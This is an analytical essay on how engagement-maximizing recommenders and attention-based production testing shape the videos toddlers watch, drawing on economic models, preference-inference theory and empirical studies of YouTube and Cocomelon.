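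In the model, a user watches one video after another. After each one, there is a probability *p* that it hooked system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next. The researchers call *p* the content's "moreishness". If system 1 isn't hooked, system 2 decides whether to stay. After each video there is a probability *q* that system 2 still wants more, and once it has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to it. Until then, a video gives it an average value of *v̄*. Every video also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. If the user visits at all, the expected number of videos *T* and the expected net benefit *S* are

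T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the videos system 2 wanted to watch, and the second covers those the user watched after system 2 wanted to stop.

Suppose *v̄* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8. With no moreishness, the user watches five videos on average, for a benefit of 10. If the platform switches to videos with *p* = 0.9, the session grows to 14 videos and the benefit drops to 1. If it instead switches to videos that hold system 2's interest for longer, with *q* at about 0.93 and *p* at zero, the session also grows to 14 videos, but the benefit rises to 28. A platform that measures only session length can't tell these two changes apart.

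If *p* rises above about 0.91, the expected benefit becomes negative. The user foresees this using System 2 and stops visiting. From the platform's side, sessions get steadily longer, up to about 15 videos, and then the user quits "cold turkey".

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement and benefit can peak at different content for only two reasons. The most engaging content may be more moreish than the most beneficial content, or it may hold system 2's interest for longer while giving less value per video. Their example of the second is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would be enough. They also prove that maximizing engagement works nearly perfectly when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Neither condition seems likely to hold for a toddler's feed, because autoplay raises moreishness in their model and children's programs probably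 differ a good deal in value.

Moreishness isn't always bad. A catchy song may hook system 1 and also be more enjoyable. Suppose that, in the example above, the average value of a video rises from 3 toward 4 as *p* rises from 0 toward 1. Increasing engagement then raises the user's benefit until they watch about six videos. Beyond that the benefit falls, reaching zero at nearly 20 videos, where engagement is highest.

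The model assumes that the platform sincerely tries to help its users. The platform goes wrong because it infers what they want from what they do, so better intentions wouldn't fix the problem.

Eliminating impulsive choices would not fix the problem either. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always pick the better of two recommended items, or neither if they would rather do something else. Popular items suit everyone fairly well, while niche items suit a few people extremely well. Engagement measures only whether the user picks something. When few enough users love niche items, a platform maximizes engagement by never offering them. Offering one item of each kind at first, then adapting to what the user picks, reduces a patient platform's engagement by about 0.1% but raises users' benefit by about 53%.

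This result is more hopeful for the toddler who loves diggers, since a platform could serve her much better by occasionally offering her a digger video, while giving up almost nothing. But the platform has to learn from her choices that she loves diggers, and autoplay gives her few chances to choose.

### When the reflective side can hardly act

In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, system 2 decides whether to visit the platform and when to leave, though it can leave only when system 1 isn't hooked. A two-year-old makes few of these decisions. A parent usually starts the session and often ends it, taking over part of system 2's role, but she acts partly for her own reasons and may be in another room.

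The paper doesn't discuss toddlers, but its formulas can be adapted to a child who can't decide to stay away. At *p* = 0.95, the average session is 24 videos, and the benefit is −9. An adult would have quit before this point, and the platform might have noticed. The toddler keeps watching as long as somebody hands her the tablet, so the platform records only higher engagement.

A parent may quit on her child's behalf, perhaps after a week of tantrums, and the resulting drop in sessions would give the platform useful evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching for longer sessions combined with fewer visitors. But a parent who badly needs 20 minutes to herself may keep handing over the tablet even if the videos do the child no good. When she does quit, the platform can't easily tell which videos led her to do so.

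Next, suppose that system 2 plays no part during the session either. The child watches until a video fails to hook her, which takes 1/(1 − *p*) videos on average. This formula contains neither *q* nor *v̄*, so the length of the session depends on how moreish the videos are and not on their value. With autoplay on, even a video that fails to hook her doesn't end the session, because the next one starts anyway. If an adult ends the session after each video with probability *r*, the average session is 1/*r* videos long, whatever the videos contain.

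Real toddlers are somewhere between these extremes and an adult. They wander off, complain and ask for particular songs, and they get better at all of this between the ages of one and three.

The model suggests that giving a toddler more options may not help. In an extension, Kleinberg and colleagues have the user choose from several thumbnails. She looks at them in random order and takes the first that attracts system 1. System 2 compares them only if none does. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of attracting system 1, system 2 decides among eight thumbnails only 17% of the time (0.8⁸). The researchers find that this can lead a platform that maximizes engagement to offer more options than are good for the user, although in some cases the opposite happens. This weakens the argument that a screen full of choices gives a toddler control.

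A more basic problem with applying the model to toddlers is that it defines a benefit by system 2's preferences. An adult has such preferences and can say the next morning that she wishes she had stopped earlier. A two-year-old has immediate likes and dislikes but hardly any considered view of how she wants to spend her afternoon, so somebody else has to decide what a good session would have been.

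### What behavior alone can't reveal

In the simple model, engagement scores from the competent chooser and the toddler have the same variance, 1.002. A platform that saw only the scores couldn't tell which viewer had produced them. It could tell the two apart by also measuring the salience of the videos, for example by counting cuts and bright colors. The toddler's engagement would correlate with salience at 0.77, compared with −0.14 for the competent chooser. This would show that the toddler follows salience, but somebody would have to measure value separately to find out whether following it is bad for her.

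Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behavior as the product of a reward function, which describes what a person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. They prove the result by showing that for any behavior and any set of wants, some planner connects the two.

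The two-year-old whose tablet played eleven minutes of plastic eggs may have wanted to watch them and acted sensibly. She may have had no preference and would have let anything play. Or she may have disliked the eggs and been unable to avoid them. All three explanations fit the log equally well. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because even an observer who could predict everything she would do couldn't tell from that which explanation was right.

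Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest account, as scientists usually do, also fails. Reversing both the wants and the planner gives an account that is about equally simple and predicts the same behavior, so a researcher can't use simplicity to tell what someone wants from its exact opposite. Some of the simplest accounts are also useless, such as one in which the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. They argue that a realistic account of human wants and biases is more complicated than these.

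To get any further, the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that observation can't supply. For adults, the usual assumption is that people mostly pick what they want, with some random slips. It is rough, but most people accept it for an evening of television. For a toddler it fails in known ways, because her errors are systematic and often come from not knowing that she has a choice. (AI developers face a related problem when they train models on ratings from people who can't check the answers.)

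Parents can often tell what a two-year-old wants. This is consistent with the theorem because they rely on assumptions, such as that a crying child is unhappy and that a child who reaches for something wants it. Armstrong and Mindermann think a few good assumptions might be enough to learn the rest from data. But the viewing log doesn't record crying or reaching, so these assumptions are of little use in interpreting it.

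### Which choices should count

Economists face a similar question when they judge whether a policy makes people better off by looking at what those people choose. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to keep choice as the standard while allowing that people choose inconsistently. In their framework, a choice depends on the available options and on an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation, such as a default option, that can affect the decision but shouldn't affect how an outside planner judges it. They count one option as unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

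Autoplay fits this description. The preschoolers in Hiniker's study had the same options with and without it, but they were more likely to keep watching with it. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, neither stopping nor continuing is unambiguously better for a child who stops without autoplay but continues with it. A recommender that counts the extra minutes as a preference for continuing therefore does so without grounds.

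Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to reduce such ambiguity by setting aside some choices. The clearest case is when a person is wrong about what the options are. They describe someone who picks one thing after hearing the options described and another after reading part of the description in a dark room. The first choice is the better guide. They also mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, which doesn't show that the visitors want to be hit by a car.

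By this standard, an analyst should probably exclude most of the viewing that a toddler's log records under autoplay. A child who doesn't know that she can cancel the next video is wrong about her options. Bernheim and Rangel want evidence for such exclusions, such as findings from psychology or a simple test of what the person knows. Hiniker's tests of whether young children understand touchscreen prompts are the right kind of evidence. The choices of a toddler who repeatedly searches for the same train video are harder to exclude.

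They go further when they discuss extreme cases, such as people with dementia, in which most or all of a person's choices are suspect, and add that "we might regard decisions by young children as inherently suspect". In such cases a person's choices give too little guidance, and they accept that somebody has to make a paternalistic judgment. Where possible, they would still base it on the choices of similar people whose decisions aren't suspect.

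It is hard to find such people for a toddler. A four-year-old can choose more competently, but she understands more of a video and may enjoy different things. A parent can choose competently, but she would pick videos for adults, such as cooking videos. Bernheim and Rangel warn against using one person's choices to stand in for another's when their emotional reactions differ. They suggest working out how competent people's choices relate to their feelings, and then predicting what a competent person with the other person's feelings would choose. For a two-year-old, this would mean predicting the choices of someone who shared her feelings about trains, for example, but understood the videos and could stop them. It would require knowing how she reacts to each video, including whether she laughs, sings along or gets upset, and watch time doesn't measure these reactions.

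## What popular videos for toddlers look like

If a toddler's attention mostly follows salience, ranking videos by that attention should make salient videos popular. In the simple model of two viewers and one catalog, the toddler's top videos are also less valuable than average, but only because of the assumption that flashier videos tend to be worse. A clean test would compare toddlers' own viewing time with separate measures of each video's salience and value. Researchers outside the platforms can't see that viewing time, so they use public view counts, lists of videos that parents copy from watch histories, and measurements of the videos themselves.

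### Which videos get the most views

Researchers at the University of Michigan coded 426 YouTube videos watched by 47 children under three, about a third of them infants. The videos came from lists of each child's ten most recent videos from 2020. The coders judged only 19% of the videos age-appropriate, meaning both suitable for children under three and made for them. Just 6% had a learning goal, while 27% contained physical violence and 48% promoted products.

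Some of these poor figures may have little to do with what holds toddlers' attention. About a fifth of the videos showed games or challenges, and the infants' lists contained more violence than those of the two-year-olds. An eight-month-old is unlikely to have picked a violent gaming video. Some lists may include a sibling's viewing, although the result held after controlling for whether the child had siblings at home.

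View counts come closer to testing the researchers' prediction that videos with more educational features would have fewer views. Several techniques that help young children follow a video were instead associated with more views.

| Feature | Share of videos | Views with the feature | Views without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pace | 73% | 13.6 million | 1.5 million |
| Names an object while showing it | 40% | 19.3 million | 4.2 million |
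| Directs attention, for example by pointing | 18% | 17.0 million | 6.2 million |
| Uses the slow, sing-song speech adults use with babies | 9% | 18.4 million | 7.2 million |

The largest gap, about ninefold, is in pace, as the model would predict. But the most-viewed videos were also easier for a small child to follow. They were generally more age-appropriate and less violent, scary and commercial. The vast majority were compilations of nursery rhymes.

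These counts include viewers of all ages, which makes the gap for pace hard to interpret. Do-it-yourself and informational videos were usually slow, and they made up as much as a third of the slow videos in the sample. Many of them probably have small audiences because few people of any age want to watch them. The coders also had a low threshold for a fast pace, generally a cut or a new idea more than once every 20 seconds. *A machine learning model to automatically identify fast-paced online videos for children* (Christensen, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which even the slow version of a film changed scenes every 15 seconds, often enough that the Michigan coders would probably have called it fast.

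The other features have a different weakness. They are teaching techniques, and creators can use them for any purpose. Of the toy videos in the sample, 65% named objects on screen and 44% directed the child's attention, but 76% promoted products and only 7% had a learning goal. An adult who points to a toy truck and names it has used both techniques, whether or not the child learns anything worth knowing.

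Still, the easier videos had more views. The researchers suggest that parents may be choosing better videos, or that YouTube's algorithm may have made such videos somewhat more popular. The first explanation fits the model's result that, in a mixed audience, a fairly small share of competent choosers is enough to make the combined signal positive.

Other researchers have drawn gloomier conclusions. The 47 children came from a larger study of children up to age eight. One of its authors said in Common Sense Media's *As Online Videos Dominate Young Kids' Screen Time* that great content for children exists on YouTube but is "not rising to the top". Christensen and Cincebeaux (2024), in *YouTube's ABCs and 123s*, examined 1,198 videos about early reading and math and found that videos were less popular if they spoke directly to the audience or covered more math topics. Those videos were for children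 of about four to six, so both results could be right, since a nursery rhyme that names a duck while showing one may be popular with toddlers even if a more demanding math lesson is unpopular with older children.

### Flashy effects and educational content

Woods and colleagues studied a larger and more recent sample. Between 2022 and 2024, they collected 1,032 different videos from the watch histories of 158 two-year-olds. Nine trained coders looked for what the researchers call "bedazzling", meaning effects that seem designed to capture attention and have nothing to do with the content, such as flashing graphics and stray giggles. They found a high level of it in 39% of the videos. Almost half the videos showed things a child might wish for, such as a treasure hunt or a perfect day at the beach.

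The coders found strong educational content in 17% of the videos they could judge. These videos might explain an idea in several ways or pause for the child to answer. Another 33% had simpler educational content, such as characters reciting colors, and the remaining half had none. *Sesame Street* and Ms. Rachel, a YouTube channel for toddlers, got some of the best scores.

The study had no comparison group of videos that toddlers don't watch, so we can't tell from these percentages whether toddlers' attention selected for these features. If 39% of all children's videos on YouTube have such effects, for example, toddlers' attention may not have selected for them. The relationships between features are more useful evidence of selection.

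Newer videos had more bedazzling (a correlation of 0.22 with upload date), more branded products, and more wish fulfillment. Woods and colleagues think this supports the idea that creators are competing for attention. But newer videos also had more educational content (0.14) and more good behavior for children to copy (0.10), which we wouldn't expect if creators were competing only to make their videos more attention-grabbing.

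The trend among watched videos may also differ from the trend among uploads. The older videos that toddlers watched in 2023 had less bedazzling than the newer ones. A video still watched after ten years has lasted much longer than most, so these older videos should have been especially flashy if attention always favored flashier videos. Effects may have become cheaper to make, or parents may return to old favorites.

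The data give little support to the model's assumption that flashier videos are worse. Bedazzling and educational content had a correlation of +0.09, so videos with more of one tended to have very slightly more of the other. Part of this weak relationship arises because newer and longer videos had more of both. Adjusting the published correlations for the videos' age and length reduces it to about +0.05.

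Woods and colleagues offer two explanations for the positive correlation. Some creators may use attention-grabbing effects in videos that do teach. Others may add a few letters or numbers to a flashy video so they can label it educational. In the second case, the letters or numbers would make a video designed to attract children appeal to parents too, since parents are more likely to put on a video that looks like a lesson.

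In the study, children's scores on self-control tasks didn't predict how attention-grabbing their videos were. If toddlers' attention shapes what they watch, those with weaker self-control might end up with flashier videos. The researchers measured self-control by asking children to wait for a snack under a clear cup, point to a small fruit hidden inside a picture of a larger one, and sort objects by a rule that was then reversed.

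This is weak evidence against the idea that individual toddlers' attention shapes what they see. Many toddlers couldn't finish the tasks, and ten videos are a small sample of anyone's viewing. With 158 children, a correlation would have to be about 0.16 or larger to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a weaker one. Salience could also affect all toddlers about equally, which would shape what is popular without creating differences between children.

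### Flicker

People find it hard to agree on how flashy a video is. Woods and colleagues tried to code videos for fast pacing but stopped because their coders couldn't do it reliably. A computer can apply the same rule to every video. Christensen and colleagues trained a model on the Michigan videos to recognize fast pacing from motion alone. When the model labeled a video fast, human coders agreed 85% of the time, compared with 72% expected by chance.

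Shepherd used a simpler measure called flicker, which is how much the brightness of the picture changes from one frame to the next. A program compares the brightness of every pixel with that of the same pixel in the previous frame, adds up the differences, and averages the totals over the whole video:

Mean flicker = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ Σₚ |Lᵢ(p) − Lᵢ₋₁(p)|

Here *n* is the number of frames and *Lᵢ(p)* is the brightness of pixel *p* in frame *i*. A still image has a flicker of zero. Movement adds a little in every frame, and a cut to a very different scene adds a lot in one frame. Shepherd chose flicker because, in leading models of visual salience, it is the strongest predictor of where people look.

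The sample consisted of videos advertised for preschoolers. Ad-supported videos came from popular YouTube Kids channels, paid videos from subscription services such as Netflix and Disney+, and public videos from PBS, the American public broadcaster. Shepherd recorded the YouTube videos without ad breaks and removed theme songs and credits from every video in the sample.

The ad-supported videos had the most flicker and the PBS videos the least. After Shepherd controlled for the year of publication, PBS videos scored about 106,000 points lower for flicker than ad-supported ones. Flicker rose by about 6,200 points a year across the sample, so this gap is equal to about 17 years of that increase.

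*Cocomelon* is a cartoon about a toddler named JJ and his family, and each episode is a song of two or three minutes. Its episodes had an average flicker of about 238,000 on YouTube and about 154,000 on Netflix. Because Shepherd shrank every video to 256 by 256 pixels, these figures mean the average pixel's brightness changed by 3.6 units per frame on YouTube and 2.4 on Netflix.

This fits the prediction well. YouTube earns money from ads while children watch, whereas Netflix charges a parent who may cancel, so YouTube has more reason to favor videos that hold a child's gaze. Comparing episodes of one show also removes many differences between producers, but other explanations are possible.

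Shepherd doesn't report controlling for the year in the *Cocomelon* comparison, so the YouTube episodes may have been newer. A difference in age is unlikely to explain the whole gap, which equals about 13 years of the general trend, unless *Cocomelon* changed much faster than other shows. The choice of episodes may matter more, because Shepherd took view counts into account when sampling YouTube videos but picked episodes of popular paid programs at random. The YouTube sample may contain more hits, such as lively dance songs. If hits have more flicker, that would support the prediction, but the gap would then be weak evidence of a difference between the two services. The services may also compress video differently, which could affect a measure this sensitive to small changes in brightness.

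*Time* reported in 2022 that *Cocomelon*'s owner tries out episodes on YouTube first, so services such as Netflix get episodes that have already done well there. If success on YouTube required high flicker, the Netflix episodes should have it too. Perhaps someone picks the successful episodes with less flicker for Netflix, or perhaps episodes can succeed on YouTube without much flicker.

All three groups in Shepherd's study contain popular videos, so the study can't show whether flicker helps a video become popular. An experiment with three- and four-year-olds watching at home provides more direct evidence about attention. According to Christensen and colleagues, the children paid more attention to a faster episode of the British program *Postman Pat* than to a slower one. In another experiment, infants looked more at faster-paced DVDs, especially at six and nine months.

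High flicker also doesn't establish that a video is bad for a child. In the *Postman Pat* study, three-year-olds paid more attention to a task after the slower episode, but four-year-olds showed no difference. In a 2011 experiment, four-year-olds did worse on tests of self-control after watching nine minutes of *SpongeBob SquarePants*, a fast-paced cartoon, than after drawing, but the two activities differ in much more than pace. A 1977 experiment compared fast and slow versions of *Sesame Street* and found that pace alone didn't change four-year-olds' attention, impulsiveness or play. As of 2025, Christensen and colleagues knew of no study that had tested the effects of fast-paced online videos.

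### How Cocomelon's makers use attention

*Cocomelon*'s stated core audience is children aged one to three, and its makers have openly used young children's attention to improve it. Its shots typically change every one to three seconds, according to The New Yorker's *SCREEN GRAB* (2024), and one of its videos from 2018 has nearly seven billion views.

The makers have used two kinds of test. The first takes place with children in a room. Shepherd and Kidd (2024), in *Visual engagement is not synonymous with learning in young children*, cite a 2022 New York Times article by Segal in describing how the show's makers play an episode for children as young as two, with another screen nearby showing ordinary real-life scenes. The makers can then see when a child looks away from the episode, and they try to reduce such moments. (*Sesame Street*'s researchers used a similar distraction decades earlier.)

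This test measures attention much better than watch time does, because it records where the child looks when she has an alternative. But a child can look away because an episode is confusing or dull, or because she has understood it and is ready for something else. If a scene is confusing, the makers could clarify it or add a giggle and a flash of color, and either change could improve the result. The test doesn't measure whether the child follows the episode or learns from it.

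The second test uses YouTube's data. When Time visited in 2022, Moonbug Entertainment, which has owned the show since 2020, was putting out a new episode on YouTube every Monday. Within days, a team in London worked out which characters, music and story lines had done well, and the writers used more of them. Richard Hickey, Moonbug's head of creative, told Time that YouTube's audience "literally tells you whether they want to watch something or not". But a one-year-old who can't stop the next video may not want to watch it, so inferring preference from behavior is as doubtful here as when a recommender does it.

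Besides using bright colors, the resulting show presents the world from a toddler's height, repeats itself a lot, and covers events that toddlers know, such as potty training and putting on shoes. The characters are kind to each other. Selecting videos for attention could favor these features too, because toddlers look longer at a time when they can follow what is happening. Adults also make decisions that no viewing data would suggest. Because many viewers are babies, the makers removed a line from one episode that called pacifiers "for babies."

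Critics think some of the educational features are aimed at parents. Dimitri Christakis, a pediatrician in Seattle, told Time that the show highlights words and mentions ideas such as left and right, but that children still learning to speak can't use them. If he is right, a video's success on YouTube depends partly on whether it looks educational to the adult who turns it on.

In 2023, Moonbug recruited the Center for Scholars and Storytellers, a research group at the University of California, Los Angeles, to review its shows and write principles for new ones. According to *'CoComelon' turns to UCLA to prove its videos aren't addictive* (2026), the center's director, Yalda Uhls, said the reviewed episodes contained some learning, but several also contained unsafe behavior.

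The Center for Scholars & Storytellers also looked for published evidence that videos can be addictive for preschoolers and found none. It found that preschoolers have more trouble learning from videos with frequent cuts, but found no harm to their attention spans. It advised Moonbug to minimize distractions when characters deal with real-life situations. Moonbug recruited the center, which calls for some caution, but the advice to cut distractions goes against what a test of attention alone would favor. In *Building Learning Principles for Preschool Video*, the center says that each of Moonbug's series now has its own learning framework, which a consultant helps to develop. Moonbug says it began using the research in late 2025, so the videos in the studies by Woods and Shepherd mostly or entirely predate that change.

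Creators with less care or money can also use viewing figures to decide what to make. *The Great Distractor* (Bridle, 2021) blames a feedback loop for disturbing knock-offs of children's cartoons like those that caused an outcry in 2017. In this loop, YouTube's recommender both picks videos and shapes what people make. The Star's *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* reports that in 2026, New York Times reporters played a *Cocomelon* video, scrolled through recommended Shorts for 15 minutes, and found that more than 40% appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. Both cases concern what YouTube offered to children, and neither shows how long toddlers watched.

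### Whether flashier videos are worse

The evidence supports the prediction about salience fairly well. Fast videos had far more views in the Michigan sample, ad-supported videos had more flicker than the others, and the makers of one of the most popular shows for toddlers edit it to keep children from looking away. None of these findings shows that toddlers' attention is the cause, but they are consistent with each other and with experiments on pace.

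The prediction about value depends on whether salient videos are worse, and here the studies disagree. In the Michigan sample, 16% of the fast videos were age-appropriate, compared with 27% of the slow ones. This is a correlation of about −0.13, which has the sign that the model assumes but is less than half as strong. The correlation that Woods and colleagues found between bedazzling and educational content is slightly positive. Putting each number into the model, with the toddler's responses to value and salience unchanged, gives these expected results for the top video of a million, in standard deviations from the average:

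| Correlation between salience and value | Where it comes from | Salience of the top video | Value of the top video |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | The model's assumption | +3.74 | −0.68 |
| −0.13 | Fast pace and age-appropriateness, Michigan videos | +3.77 | −0.02 |
| +0.09 | Bedazzling and educational content, Woods and colleagues | +3.81 | +0.81 |

The top video is extremely salient in every row, but its value ranges from clearly below average to clearly above. These numbers are rough, partly because simple codes, such as fast or slow, tend to make correlations look weaker than they are. Both samples also contain only videos that children had watched. If a video can get into a child's history either by being flashy or because a parent thinks it is educational, the two qualities will look more opposed among watched videos than they are across YouTube.

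Educational content is only part of a video's value. In Woods and colleagues' sample, videos with more bedazzling had more branded products (a correlation of 0.27) and slightly more bad behavior (0.12), so someone who minds advertising and rudeness would find the flashy videos somewhat worse. Flashier videos also had more wish fulfillment (0.30), which many toddlers presumably enjoy. Whether they are worse overall depends on how a person weighs these features.

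Given the measured correlations, the most popular videos for toddlers needn't be worse than average, and the claim that selecting for toddlers' attention favors bad videos isn't well supported. The clearer problem is that ranking by attention passes over better videos. Even in the table's most favorable row, the toddler's top video has a value of +0.81, while a competent chooser's top video from the same catalog would have a value of +3.81.

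## Which signals could replace the child's behavior

A platform needs somebody other than the toddler to judge videos if it is to find the better ones that ranking by attention misses. Producers could test videos on children before release, experts could rate finished videos, and parents could say what they want. The platform could also measure videos automatically, or stop counting behavior that nobody chose.

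### Testing videos before release

In the 1960s, *Sesame Street*'s researchers built a slide projector called "the distractor". According to Liukas's *How to get to Sesame Street*, it showed a new color picture every seven and a half seconds while an assistant noted whether the children were watching the pictures or the program. The producers released an episode only when it scored more than 90% for attention.

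*Cocomelon*'s makers run almost the same attention test as *Sesame Street*'s researchers, who also tested learning. *Formative Research in the Production of Television for Children* (Palmer, 1973) describes a method that set behavioral goals, or things a child should be able to do after watching, and tested whether children met them. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, these tests came to include letter recognition.

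PBS Kids adopted the same approach. David Lowenstein, a former executive there, said on the Brookings Institution panel that the team sets learning goals before anyone writes a script, then tests unfinished episodes on children. If the children get confused, lose interest or don't learn what the team intended, the team changes the episode.

A learning goal changes what producers do when a child looks away. Suppose children stop watching a scene in which a character counts four ducks. A team that measures only attention might just add a flash of color, while a team with a learning goal also asks the children to count four ducks. If they can, the scene has worked, and it doesn't matter much that they looked away. If they can't, more color probably won't help, and the team might try slower counting. Children still have to pay some attention, because they can't learn much from a scene they don't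 watch, but the team doesn't rate a scene higher for holding more attention than that.

Attention would have been an almost useless guide to the value of some episodes. In 1983, *Sesame Street* had to explain the death of its storekeeper, Mr. Hooper, after the actor who played him died. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Sesame Street* entry, the episode had three messages: Mr. Hooper was dead, he wouldn't be coming back, and everyone would miss him. Before the broadcast, researchers tested whether children understood them.

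A platform could use such tests by favoring producers who run them and publish the results. It could also offer only tested programs, which would remove the need for most ranking. YouTube has taken a small step toward working with producers. Tubefilter (2025) reported that nearly 20 children's creators and distributors, including *Cocomelon*'s owner, had joined YouTube's initiative for "high-quality, age-appropriate content", but joining doesn't show that their programs would pass such a test.

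Testing is expensive. Lowenstein said that an 11-minute story can take months of research, curriculum design and sessions with families, while some AI video channels release thousands of videos a month, according to Rachel Franz of Fairplay. Producers who graded their own work could also inflate their results by choosing easy goals or testing slightly older children. And toddlers are harder to test than the preschoolers for whom *Sesame Street* was designed, because a two-year-old can point to a duck but can't explain a story event such as Mr. Hooper's death.

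### Ratings by experts

Experts can rate existing videos. In *Class Prototypes based Contrastive Learning for Classifying Multi-Label and Fine-Grained Educational Videos* (Gupta, Roy and colleagues, 2025), education researchers labeled 193 hours of YouTube videos for 18 kindergarten topics in reading and math. Each trainee first coded 50 videos that two experts had already coded, and could start work after agreeing with them more than 90% of the time. After four weeks of training, agreement reached 95%, and coding a minute of video then took about a minute. In a related project, Christensen and Cincebeaux required 80% agreement.

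These percentages make the task look easier than it is. A typical video in the dataset had about three of 19 possible labels (the 18 topics plus one for no educational content), so if agreement is counted label by label, a coder who ticked nothing would still agree about 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The Michigan coders who studied videos watched by children under three reached a kappa of 1.00 on whether a video was age-appropriate, but only 0.64 to 0.78 on whether it was fast-paced. Gupta and colleagues also dropped videos on which their coders disagreed, but a platform has to rank those videos too.

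Agreement also shows only that coders apply a rule the same way. In the dataset, any spoken or sung letter name counts as teaching letter names. Two experts could agree that a video meets this rule even if no child learns a letter from it.

A platform could start by having people rate the videos that toddlers watch most. If two people each rated the 50,000 most popular ones, spending an average of 15 minutes on each, the work would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 full-time coders for a year, which YouTube could easily afford. Rating every video is not feasible. Christensen and Cincebeaux cite 500 hours of video uploaded to YouTube every minute, which would keep 30,000 coders busy around the clock. New videos are a bigger difficulty, because a rule that keeps unrated videos out of recommendations would hurt creators who are just starting.

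Even mediocre ratings could help a great deal. In the simple model of value and salience, suppose experts' ratings correlate with value at only 0.5, and the platform keeps the best-rated tenth of its million videos. A random pick from that tenth has an expected value of +0.88, compared with −0.68 for the video that ranks first by toddlers' engagement.

Ratings would also add information that view counts don't contain. Among the reading and math videos that Christensen and Cincebeaux studied, individual indicators of quality had almost no correlation with view counts (−0.07 to +0.01). However, a lenient rating standard would exclude few videos, because 84% were primarily educational and had at least one other sign of quality. Only 7% of the math videos made math part of a story.

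YouTube already uses expert judgment in its ranking. Its *Best practices for kids & family content* sets out principles that the company developed with child development specialists. The principles favor videos that encourage kindness, curiosity, imagination and life skills. They count against videos that are heavily promotional, hard to follow or "deceptively educational", meaning the title or thumbnail promises a lesson the video doesn't deliver. YouTube recommends high-quality Made for Kids videos more, and it can limit ads on low-quality ones or suspend channels that focus on them from its revenue-sharing program.

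YouTube's *Enabling a high quality kids experience* reports that viewing of content that reflects the company's principles rose by more than 45% in the YouTube Kids app after YouTube started using them in recommendations. In response, some creators replaced junk food with healthy food, and the toy-review channel Ryan's World moved toward science experiments. The principles clearly changed what children saw, but YouTube decides which videos meet them, and the increase in viewing doesn't measure what children gained from it.

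### Automatic measures

A program can compute flicker, Shepherd's measure of how much a picture's brightness changes between frames, for every video with very little processing. The platform could use it to adjust watch time in its rankings, so that a flashy video would need more minutes of viewing than a calm one to get the same score.

How well this works depends on how closely the measure tracks salience. In the model, suppose the platform estimates how much engagement usually rises with flicker and subtracts that amount from each video's score. The toddler's top video of a million would then have these expected values:

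| Correlation of flicker with salience | One viewer's engagement | Noise averaged away over many homes |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −0.68 | −0.88 |
| 0.7 | −0.15 | −0.23 |
| 0.9 | +0.32 | +0.66 |
| 1.0 | +0.69 | +4.64 |

With a perfect measure of salience, more data becomes extremely useful again, because the engagement that salience doesn't explain mostly reflects toddlers' slight preference for better videos. But if the measure's correlation with salience is below about 0.78, the top-ranked video is still worse than average. Flicker probably falls below that threshold, since it leaves out sound, faces and anything strange or surprising.

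Flicker would become a worse measure of salience once producers knew it was being used. They could dim the flashes and add giggles, or use bizarre images like those Jenny Radesky showed on the Brookings panel, such as a pregnant vulture and a horse with two arms as well as four legs. Flicker would fall while salience stayed high, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Rewarding low flicker would also favor a slideshow over a good cartoon. Penalizing only extreme flicker would be harder to abuse in this way.

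Software can also approximate the experts' judgments. Gupta and colleagues trained a model on their coders' labels. When they set it so that 80% of the labels it assigned were correct, it found 85.5% of the coders' labels. It found 75.4% from a transcript alone but only 19.6% from the pictures alone, so it relied heavily on words, which a producer can easily add.

The words can also contradict the pictures. Radesky's *How the Attention Economy Impacts Young Children* describes an AI-generated alphabet video in which the narrator says "H for Hat" over a picture of a hat, while the text on screen reads "Hate". In another video, the lyrics count eight forks and the picture shows ten. A system that relies mainly on the transcript could count both as lessons.

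Checking videos for problems instead of lessons is also difficult. For *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (2026), Mi, Zhang and colleagues had three experts in child education label 605 AI-generated videos for 26 kinds of risk to children of about three to six, such as dangerous behavior to copy or distorted bodies. They compared AI models' labels with the experts'. The best model scored 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the experts' labels it found. When the researchers merged the risks into six broad categories, it scored 0.75.

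The researchers' own system, which repeatedly questions a video before judging it, raised a small model's score from 0.24 to 0.45 on the detailed labels. But it samples only 64 frames per video, or about one every ten seconds in an eleven-minute video, and it missed a problem that appeared only briefly. It also mistook a cartoon pig's stiff movements for abnormal behavior. Newer models would probably do better. For now, such systems seem more useful for choosing which videos a person should check than for ranking videos without human review.

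### Parents' choices as data

Parents can judge things that neither experts nor software can, because they know what the viewing is for. YouTube Kids lets parents limit a child to content they have approved, and block videos and channels. The New York Times' *How generated AI videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* reported in 2026 that YouTube had announced new controls for setting time limits.

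These controls mainly affect one family's viewing, but a platform could also learn from many families' choices. A block is much clearer evidence than a short watch, because a parent has to decide against a particular video or channel and find the control. The platform would need to compare the number of blocks with the size of the audience, since a channel blocked by 50 of 1,000 families has a worse record than one blocked by 500 of a million.

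A timer shows roughly how long the parent wanted the child to watch. This gives the platform a reason not to penalize a video that the timer cuts short, and not to reward videos for keeping the child watching past the planned time.

Relying on parents to approve and block channels leaves most of the work to them. Radesky said parents tell her that blocking unwanted channels is a lot of work. Those with the least time would probably contribute the least data. Creators could ask fans to approve their channels, and competitors could use fake accounts to block them. Parents who haven't watched a video may also approve it because it looks educational.

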